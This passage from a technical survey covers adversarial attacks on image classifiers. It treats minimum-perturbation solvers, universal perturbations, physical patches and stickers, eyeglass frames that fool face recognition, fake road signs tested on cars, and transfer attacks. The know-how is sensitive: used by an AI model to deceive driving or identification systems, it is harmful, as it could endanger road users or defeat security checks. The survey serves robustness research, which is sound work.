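and steps towards the nearest. That need not be the rival with the second-highest score. In the toy sign classifier, with logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield", suppose the gradient differences have lengths of 1 for "speed limit" and 3 for "yield". The distances are then 2 and 1, so DeepFool heads for "yield".

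On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favours DeepFool because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM one ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, and measured its perturbations in ℓ2, which FGSM doesn't optimise. The comparison with Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack is fairer. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks' perturbations were almost equally small (2.3% and 2.4% of the image's length), but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50.

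### Changing only a few pixels

DeepFool in its ℓ2 form alters nearly every pixel. In the same month, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, published a targeted attack that alters as few as it can, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It computes the gradient of every output with respect to every pixel and works as follows:

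1. For each pair of pixels, find α, the rate at which raising both increases the target's logit, and β, the combined rate for all the other logits.
2. Among the pairs with α positive and β negative, pick the one with the largest value of −αβ.
3. Push both pixels to their extreme value.
4. Repeat until the classifier gives the target label or the attack has used up its allowance of pixels.

On MNIST, JSMA reached its target 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

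The search over pairs doesn't scale to large images. A 299 × 299 ImageNet photograph has 268,203 values, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* estimates that checking every pair would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. Without pairs, JSMA's success rate drops sharply. The selection rule also treats all rival categories alike. It rejects a change that adds 10 to the target's logit and 15 to the least likely category's, even if that category is so far behind that the increase doesn't affect the answer.

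### The Carlini–Wagner attack

DeepFool stops once the label changes and never looks for a closer example. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method of 2013 and worked through its parts one by one. Their ℓ2 attack solves

$$\min_{w} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad x+\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$$

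The loss *f* is the targeted form of the CW loss, the margin by which the target *t* trails the leading category. If the attacker wants the toy stop sign classified as "yield", the loss starts at 4 − 1 = 3. With κ set to 0, the loss stays at zero once the target leads, so only the distance term remains, which moves the image back towards the original. With a positive κ, the attack continues until the target leads by κ.

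Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST with randomly chosen targets. The logit margin always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about 25% longer. The same margin computed from softmax scores succeeded only 44% of the time, because those scores barely change near the original image. With another softmax-based loss, the average loss weight *c* was about a million. Such a large weight lets the search start, but it overwhelms the distance term as soon as the gradient grows.

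The tanh function replaces clipping. Its output always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel value stays between 0 and 1 whatever *w* is, and the attacker can use any standard optimiser. The choice between tanh and clipping matters less than the choice of loss. With the logit margin as the loss, clipping after each step gave an average distance of 3.41, slightly better than tanh.

The constant *c* multiplies the loss here, whereas in Szegedy and colleagues' version it multiplies the distance, so raising *c* has the opposite effect. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest *c* that works. In 70% of cases on MNIST, the resulting distance was within 5% of the smallest distance that any *c* gave. The attack then rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels. If rounding undoes the misclassification, the attack adjusts pixels one at a time to restore it.

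On ImageNet, the untargeted attack changed images by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The targeted version needed an average of 0.96 to reach a random label and 2.22 to reach the least likely one.

Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to two other norms. A plain penalty on the ℓ∞ norm fails because it affects only the largest change. When the optimiser shrinks it, another becomes the largest, and the search alternates between them. Their version penalises every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by a tenth each time all the changes fall below it. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack on all pixels, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails. With random targets, this changed 16 pixels on MNIST, while JSMA needed at least 45.

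### How it defeated defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains one network on the softmax outputs of another with the same architecture. During training, both networks divide their logits by a temperature *T*, often 100, before the softmax. After training, the second network runs without this division. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also resisted FGSM.

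The defence works by making the logits larger. A network that learns to give confident answers after dividing its logits by 100 ends up with logits about 100 times as large. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The gradient then rounds to zero, as in the previous section's example with logits of 400, 200 and 100. This left L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that the defence's developers used in their evaluation without a gradient to follow.

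In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the logits again before the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their three new attacks, published in August, use the logits directly and succeeded on every image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 under all three norms.

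An attack with no limit on distance should almost always succeed, so the success rate slightly exaggerates the defence's failure, and the distances are a better measure of what distillation achieved. With random targets, the average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* calls the benefit marginal, although the CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled. A distance of 0.60 still changes each of the image's 3,072 values by an average (root-mean-square) of less than three brightness levels. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST had almost no effect on the distance (a correlation of −0.05), while JSMA's success rate fell steeply.

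One result remains unexplained. Dividing the logits by *T* repairs the L-BFGS attack but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why.

### What the perturbations look like

Minimum-ℓ∞ perturbations are a faint, even noise over the whole image. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could produce any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change nobody can see. Minimum-ℓ2 perturbations are also faint but less even, with larger changes where the classifier is more sensitive. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows an example in which a perturbation of length 0.7 changed the classifier's label from curly-coated retriever to microwave. Over the image's 268,203 values, that is a root-mean-square change of about a third of one brightness level.

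Minimum-ℓ0 perturbations change a few pixels by a large amount. The changes are plainly visible on MNIST digits, but on ImageNet an untargeted attack needed to change only 48 of 89,401 pixels on average. The ℓ0 norm doesn't require the changed pixels to be next to each other. In the linear example, any 61 values that can change enough will do, so the result need not look like a compact sticker.

The patterns also don't have to look like the target. When JSMA was used to make a classifier label a black image as each digit in turn, people could recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their stronger attacks, and none of the digits were recognisable, so the resemblance evidently came from changes the classifier didn't need.

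### Faster solvers

The search for *c* makes the Carlini–Wagner attack slow. Rony and colleagues found that the best value on MNIST varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no such constant. It keeps the perturbation at a set length ε and changes that length as it goes:

1. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
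2. If the image before the step was already adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixels to the valid range.

In the linear example, the boundary is 1.0825 away. With γ = 0.05 and a starting length of 1, the length grows to 1.05 and then 1.1025, which crosses the boundary. After that it alternates between the two sides. Each shrink-and-grow pair multiplies the length by 1 − γ², or 0.9975, so by step 16 the attack has an adversarial example at 1.0834, within 0.1% of the minimum. On a deep network, the attack also has to improve the direction while it adjusts the length.

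In about 100 steps, DDN found perturbations almost as small as those from the Carlini–Wagner attack. For untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it found smaller perturbations in under 10 minutes than the Carlini–Wagner attack found in over 35 hours.

Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), from 2020, improves on DeepFool. Like DeepFool, it projects onto a linear estimate of the boundary, but it biases each step towards the original image. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it moves part of the way back towards the original and continues the search from there.

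The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from 2021, extends the idea of adjusting the change's length during the search to all four norms. After a success, it shrinks the permitted size towards that of the smallest successful change so far, and otherwise it enlarges the permitted size (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*).

### How the solvers compare

Researchers usually test a new attack on networks and with a computing budget they chose themselves. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of published attacks with the same limit of 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

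To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues first take the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. These distances give a reference curve of robust accuracy against ε, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. The optimality index compares the areas under the two curves up to ε₀:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho_0 \varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0 \varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

where ρ₀ is clean accuracy. Take two images that the classifier gets right, with best distances of 1 and 2. The reference area is 1.5. An attack that finds distances of 1.5 and 2 has an area of 1.75, so its index is (2 − 1.75)/(2 − 1.5), or 50%. An index of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better.

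On CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first under ℓ2 with 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. Auto-PGD also led under ℓ∞ with 97.6%. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so these results suggest that a strong search for high loss, repeated at different budgets, solves the minimum-norm problem about as well as a dedicated solver. Under ℓ1 the leader was PDPGD (93.2%), which adjusts the weight on misclassification during the search instead of restarting for each new weight. Under ℓ0 the leader was σ-zero (98.4%), which replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. FGSM scored 62.9% under ℓ∞, and DeepFool scored 40.6% under ℓ2.

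The comparisons involving the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack and FAB need care. The best Carlini–Wagner implementation averages about 82%, but Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the attack to fit a limit of 2,000 queries. Carlini and Wagner had allowed up to 200,000 steps per image when they compared losses. FAB scored between 86% and 97% on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks but about 1% on the fifth, whose defence obscures its gradients. DeepFool also scored about 1% on that network, while DDN scored 83%. A linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is probably worthless when the slope changes erratically, and a method that uses only the gradient's direction is probably affected less.

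Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and most shorten their steps as they run. Implementation details can matter as much as the algorithm. Under ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code but 26% in a library that ran five random starts by default and so used up its queries early. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while another implementation scored 97% with the DLR loss.

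### Which solvers complement each other

No attack scored 100%, so different attacks must do best on different images. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues worked out how best to divide a fixed number of queries among seven solvers, including a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. Their procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever run raises the optimality index most per query. They chose the allocations on 17 networks trained to resist attacks and tested them on 13 others. The table gives each solver's total queries per image, including random restarts and runs aimed at particular labels.

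| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 3,200; PDPGD 600; FMN 200 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | Auto-PGD 2,900; PDPGD 800; FMN 300 | Auto-PGD 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | Auto-PGD 1,600; PDGD 1,400; ALMA 1,000 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; Auto-PGD 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD 3,200; FMN 800 | Auto-PGD 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

(PDGD is a close relative of PDPGD, and ALMA also adjusts its penalty during the search.)

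Most of the extra queries go to new starting points and new target labels, since no single run may exceed 1,000 queries. The procedure always splits Auto-PGD's queries between cross-entropy and the DLR loss, which fits the earlier evidence that each loss finds examples the other misses. FMN gets only a few hundred queries under ℓ0 and ℓ1, but the procedure never drops it, even at 12,000 queries.

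On the 13 test networks, increasing the queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average index from 97.8% to 98.9% under ℓ1, from 98.8% to 99.6% under ℓ2, and from 99.3% to 99.6% under ℓ∞. At 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's index on at least 10 of the 13 networks under each of these norms.

DDN, the joint leader under ℓ2 in AttackBench, gets no queries. One reason is that an attack is useful in a combination for finding what the others miss, and DDN may mostly duplicate them. The choice of networks also matters. In AttackBench, ALMA beat DDN on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and on one with standard adversarial training, but did much worse on two networks with unusual defences, which lowered its average. The 2026 pool consists mainly of networks with adversarial training, where ALMA does well.

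## Can one perturbation fool a classifier on many inputs?

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes a classifier's answer on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a δ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\text{label}(x+\delta) \neq \text{label}(x)\big] \ge q$$

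Here μ is the distribution of natural images, and *q* is the share of them that the attacker wants to affect. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. The correct label does not matter, so a change from one wrong label to another also counts.

### Building a universal perturbation

The algorithm applies DeepFool to one image after another and adds up the results:

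1. Start with δ = 0 and a set of sample images.
2. Take the next image *x*. If *x* + δ already gets a different label from *x*, skip it.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from *x* + δ to find the smallest extra change *r* that alters the label.
4. Replace δ with δ + *r*, then clip or shrink the result to fit the budget.
5. Keep going through the sample images until the fooling rate on them reaches *q*.

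A change that helps with one image can undo the effect on another, so the algorithm usually needs several passes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per category, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255. They then added it to 50,000 new images and tried it on five networks other than the one they had computed it for.

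| Network used to compute δ | Fooling rate on that network | Highest on another network | Lowest on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 42.1% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 46.2% | 39.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 53.6% |

The attacker needs few sample images. A perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per category, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's classifications on new images.

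In a two-class linear classifier, adding the same perturbation to every image pushes images of one class over the boundary and images of the other class further from it. Something similar seems to happen in deep networks. On GoogLeNet, the universal perturbation sent most images to a few "dominant" labels, although the algorithm doesn't target any particular label.

When the boundary is curved, it is less obvious why one direction works for so many images. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the nearby boundary. If these perpendicular directions were unrelated across images, a universal perturbation would do little better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions for many images on CaffeNet and found that most lay close to a low-dimensional space. A random combination of the 100 main directions changed 38% of labels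 on new images, while an unrestricted random vector of the same length changed 10%. The algorithm's perturbation changed 85% at that length.

The universal perturbation had a length of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about five brightness levels per value. The same paper's estimates put a typical image only about 50 from the decision boundary, so the universal perturbation is about 40 times as long as an attack on a single image needs to be.

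### Surviving the camera

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to put the perturbation in the scene for a camera to photograph. In their face recognition study *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured how difficult this is. Their digital attack on whole faces changed each pixel by an average of 1.7 brightness levels, but printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9.

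Kurakin and colleagues had already shown that some adversarial images still work after printing if the camera views the page almost straight on, but other angles are harder. A universal perturbation works on many images, but that doesn't make it work under many viewing conditions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports preliminary tests in which universal perturbations were no more inherently resistant to changes in viewing conditions than ordinary ones.

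Athalye and colleagues put the viewing conditions into the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\log p_t(T(x')) - \lambda \, d\big(T(x'), T(x)\big)\Big]$$

where *T* is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and *T*(*x*′) is the picture that reaches the classifier. The first term rewards a high score for the target label *t*. The second penalises visible change, with *d* measuring differences in colour roughly as people perceive them.

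At each step, the attacker draws a batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves along the average. For a solid object, *x*′ is the texture, the colour pattern on its surface. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so *T*(*x*′) = *Mx*′ + *b*. If *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of log *p*<sub>t</sub> with respect to the pixels of picture *i*, the average gradient for the texture is

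$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i^{\top} g_i$$

Suppose a texture has two adjustable values and the camera may see it from the left or the right. Raising the first value by one unit raises the target's score by 5 from the left but lowers it by 5 from the right. Raising the second by one unit raises the score by 2 from either side. An attack computed only for the left view follows that view's gradient, (5, 2). A step of length 1 in that direction raises the score by 5.4 from the left but lowers it by 3.9 from the right. The average of the two views' gradients is (0, 2), and a step of length 1 along it raises the score by 2 from both sides.

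Averaging cancels the changes that depend on one viewpoint and keeps those that work from all of them. It also reduces the effect of each unit of change, from 5.4 to 2 in this example, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues made flat images that had to withstand turns of up to 22.5 degrees and textures for solid objects that had to work at any rotation. In simulation, the textures needed about 100 times the average colour change of the flat images.

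"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a physical test using a turtle 3D-printed in colour and designed to make an ImageNet classifier label it "rifle", a target chosen at random. The simulated transformations included any rotation, lighting from half to double strength, camera noise and printing errors in each colour channel. Of 100 photographs taken from around the turtle, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as another wrong class and 2 as a turtle. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" got that label in 59 photographs and the correct one in 10. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

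EOT doesn't guarantee success under conditions outside the chosen distribution. Athalye and colleagues call their model of printing and photography crude, but it was evidently good enough for these two objects.

### Patches that work in any scene

The turtle's texture works from many angles, but it belongs to one object. An adversarial patch is a picture that the attacker can put beside any object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. Inside its region, the patch replaces the original pixels completely, and everything outside stays the same. They chose the patch *u* to solve

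$$\max_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,T}\big[\log p_t(A(u, x, l, T))\big]$$

where *A* rotates and scales the patch by *T* and pastes it into image *x* at location *l*. The average covers images as well as positions and transformations, so the patch can't depend on any particular background.

In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the ImageNet classifier VGG16 labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker, or patch, on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the patch on five networks together, including VGG16. In digital tests, they also trained patches on four of the networks and tried them on the fifth. Both kinds of patch worked far better than a same-sized photograph of a real toaster.

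Brown and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits the requirement that an ImageNet classifier give one label even when a picture shows several things. The classifier learns to label the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They expected an object detector, which finds and labels each object separately, to detect both a toaster and the banana.

The patch has to be much larger than a perturbation aimed at one image. When printed, it also fooled a phone app that the researchers had no access to, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. They had not corrected for the printer's colours, which may have weakened the patch.

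### Stickers and eyeglasses

Stickers on a road sign combine the two ideas. The pattern has to stay within a small region, as a patch does, but it only has to work on one sign. The stop-sign experiment mentioned in the first section comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, RP2, solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda\|m \cdot \delta\|_p + \text{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{i}\, L\big(\theta;\, x_i + T_i(m \cdot \delta),\, t\big)$$

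The mask *m* is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The photographs *x*<sub>i</sub> show real signs at different distances and angles, with some synthetic variations added, and *T*<sub>i</sub> fits the stickers to the sign's position in each one. NPS, Sharif and colleagues' non-printability score, multiplies a colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce, so the product is zero if the colour matches one of them.

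To decide where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first computed a perturbation over the whole sign with an ℓ1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in the most sensitive areas. They then limited the perturbation to stickers in those areas and optimised it again with an ℓ2 penalty.

Black and white stickers on a real stop sign fooled a classifier that the researchers had trained on 17 kinds of US road sign. The classifier classified the sign as "speed limit 45" from all 15 fixed positions tested, at 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees off centre. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, the attack worked on 84.8% of the sampled frames. New stickers for a second classifier succeeded from 12 of the 15 positions and on 87.5% of the frames.

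The researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand to match the images used in the optimisation. With looser, partly random crops, the average success rate fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A driving system also has to find the sign before it can classify it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group soon showed in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the best object detectors of the time still recognised these stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended RP2 to fool the YOLO detector.

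Sharif and colleagues had worked on the narrower problem of finding one pattern that fools a classifier on many photographs of the same person's face. They optimised the colours of eyeglass frames over 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer, shifting and rotating the frames slightly at each step. Besides the non-printability score, they penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly. The frames covered about 6% of the image and cost about $0.22 to print.

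Three of the researchers wore the frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera. They tried to fool two networks, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. When they aimed only to avoid recognition, they succeeded 97% to 100% of the time in five of the six tests. In the sixth, the wearer was the only person with glasses in the network's training data, and the standard frames never worked. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, worked 80% of the time.

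Each researcher also tried to pass for one randomly chosen person on each network. Four of these six attempts succeeded in at least 87% of photographs, including one in which a man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich. The other two succeeded in only about 16%. When the network had to reach a minimum confidence before naming anyone, the success rate fell to zero for those two attempts and to 48% for the Jovovich attempt.

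Later designs include eyeglass frames produced by a generator trained on real eyeglasses (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, *Adversarial Generative Nets*, 2018) and fabric face masks printed with universal perturbations. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that flat accessories like these are less effective against commercial systems and that anti-spoofing checks can detect them.

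### Triggers in a model nobody altered

These patterns work like triggers, although nobody altered the models. Putting the toaster patch in a scene makes an ordinary classifier output a label the attacker chose in advance, as the post-it note does with a trojaned classifier, and the attacker doesn't need to compute anything further. Brown and colleagues point out that one person can make a patch and share it online for others to print. Sharif and colleagues explicitly assumed an attacker who could not tamper with the training data.

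Some adversarial attacks can reuse one pattern on many inputs, contrary to the usual claim that every input needs a new computation. How widely a pattern can be reused varies. The toaster patch works in almost any scene, the stickers work on one type of sign, and the eyeglasses work for one wearer.

The attacker has less control over how the pattern looks than someone planting a trojan, who can pick an ordinary yellow post-it and train the model to respond to it. Eykholt and colleagues gave their stickers the outline of graffiti, and Brown and colleagues made a patch that resembled tie-dye and kept much of its effectiveness. But within those limits, the optimisation still has to find colours that the model already responds to.

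### From the simulator to the road

That difference matters most when the attacker has no access to the model, as with a production car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, including RP2, on four recent car models from major brands. They computed patterns on public detectors, attached them to real stop and speed limit signs, and drove past at 5 miles per hour. They were trying to stop the car from displaying the sign.

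Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source detector, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two worked in all three runs. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, and one used RP2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for detectors other than the ones used to compute the attacks.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to memory. In three of the four models, a sign shown for one second and then removed stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car might detect the sign, while a fake sign needs to work only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each chance hides it all ten times with only 35% probability. A fake sign that the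 car detects with only 10% probability at each chance is detected at least once with 65% probability.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that failed twice had it. The patterns probably didn't suit most of the cars' unknown detectors.

Fake signs have worked much better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a detector's loss to steer a text-to-image model towards pictures that resemble street art or logos but which detectors classify as road signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% saw a stop sign in such a picture, compared with 90% for a real one. Outdoors, 60-centimetre posters fooled the detector in 83.3% of video frames at distances of up to 30 metres. The fake stop sign's success rate fell from 85.4%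 in sunshine to 47.8% at night, but the fake speed limit sign's stayed above 96% in all conditions.

In tests on two production cars on a sunny afternoon, the posters made a false sign appear on the display in 97% of runs. The researchers recorded what the display showed, not whether the car braked. They tested emergency stops only in the CARLA driving simulator, where the car stopped in all ten trials.

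Most of the work from 2026 has the same gap between what a camera model gets wrong and what a full-size car does:

- Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, put changing patches on a screen at the back of a lead car to steer the vehicle behind it towards the attacker's destination. Instead of averaging over conditions as EOT does, they optimised each patch for the worst background and sensor readings within set limits. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes in CARLA, but the physical test used a DonkeyCar, a small model car.
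- *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a universal patch on recorded driving data. The share of cases in which one driving planner came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.
- *Dynamic Deception* (2026) put patches on pedestrians' T-shirts and kept the whole-car test in simulation, because a real one would be expensive and might endanger people.

A detector's errors don't always change how a self-driving car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time could have no effect on the complete system, which also tracks objects and plans a path.

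Some of the loss comes earlier, between the printer and the camera. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), printed attacks on traffic signs became less successful with distance, although the A4 prints were also much smaller than real signs. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that the patch layout that did best in digital tests was generally the weaker one after printing, so a simulation may not rank attacks correctly. The loss isn't inevitable, since *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success after printing and placement in real scenes.

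In a small test from August 2026, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* reused the older RP2 attack, covering 19% of a real speed limit sign with two paper bars. In photos taken from under five metres, four ordinary networks classified the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. The bars were generated using other models, so this was not the strongest possible attack.

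*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) showed one of the year's clearest effects on a real driving system without using gradients. The attack used simple repeating patterns to confuse stereo cameras, which judge distance by matching two views of a scene. In a real driving setting, half a second of exposure triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The team tested speeds of up to 40 km/h only in the CARLA simulator.

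## What can an attacker do without a usable gradient?

Anyone who attacks a commercial system from outside, like the researchers who tested doctored road signs on production cars, can't compute its model's gradient. An attacker who has the whole model may still find that its gradient is zero, random or misleading, as happened with defensive distillation.

### Borrowing another model's gradient

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate model they control, then uses it on the victim model. Papernot and colleagues showed how to build a surrogate when the victim returns only labels. The attacker sends the victim a small set of images, records the labels and trains a network on the labeled images. The attacker then uses that network's gradients to create variations of the images, has the victim label those too, and trains again. For a standard task such as ImageNet,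 the attacker can download a public network instead of training a surrogate.

A first-order estimate shows when a borrowed gradient works. Let *g*<sub>s</sub> and *g*<sub>v</sub> be the input gradients of the surrogate and the victim at the same image, and φ the angle between them. A step of ℓ2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by about

$$\varepsilon \, \frac{g_s \cdot g_v}{\|g_s\|_2} = \varepsilon \, \|g_v\|_2 \cos\varphi$$

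The victim's own gradient would raise it by ε‖*g*<sub>v</sub>‖₂, and the borrowed one achieves a fraction cos φ of that. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, the boundary was 1.08 away. If the two models agree moderately, with a cosine of 0.3, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 3.6. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 and would require a length of 60.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same link in real networks, where perturbations transfer more often when the two networks' gradients point in similar directions (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, 2026). Sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee transfer. They tested two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one trained to resist attacks, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. PGD examples computed on the ordinary network fooled the attack-resistant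 one on 0.4% of images, and examples computed on the attack-resistant network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

### Making perturbations carry over

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) compared over a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows the average share of images that each group of networks misclassified. Every row but one used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The convolutional networks, like the ResNet-50, apply small filters across the image, while vision transformers process it as a sequence of patches.

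| Attack | Surrogate | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| With momentum and input diversity | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| With momentum and four surrogates | 99.4% to 100% | (used as surrogates) | 54.4% |
| OPS, the best attack with one surrogate | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

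The basic iterative method is twice as successful as FGSM on the surrogate but transfers less well. Over ten steps, it climbs to a peak in the loss that may exist only in that one network. Momentum reduces this overfitting by adding each new gradient to a running total:

$$m_{k+1} = \mu\, m_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_k)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\, \text{sign}(m_{k+1})\big)$$

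Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm gives them all the same weight before the decay factor μ shrinks the older ones. The running sum then builds up along directions that persist from step to step, since those that keep reversing cancel out.

Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, so the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once to find changes that raise the loss on all of them. Both methods resemble the averaging over viewpoints used to make the adversarial 3D-printed turtle. OPS goes further by combining many random transformations with random perturbations at each step.

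These rates are higher than the rule of thumb from 2020, when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

The benchmark's conditions favour the attacker, though, because a budget of 16/255 is large and any wrong label counts as a success. In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested OPS under stricter conditions, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and three newer architectures as victims. They used only images that all the networks had classified correctly.

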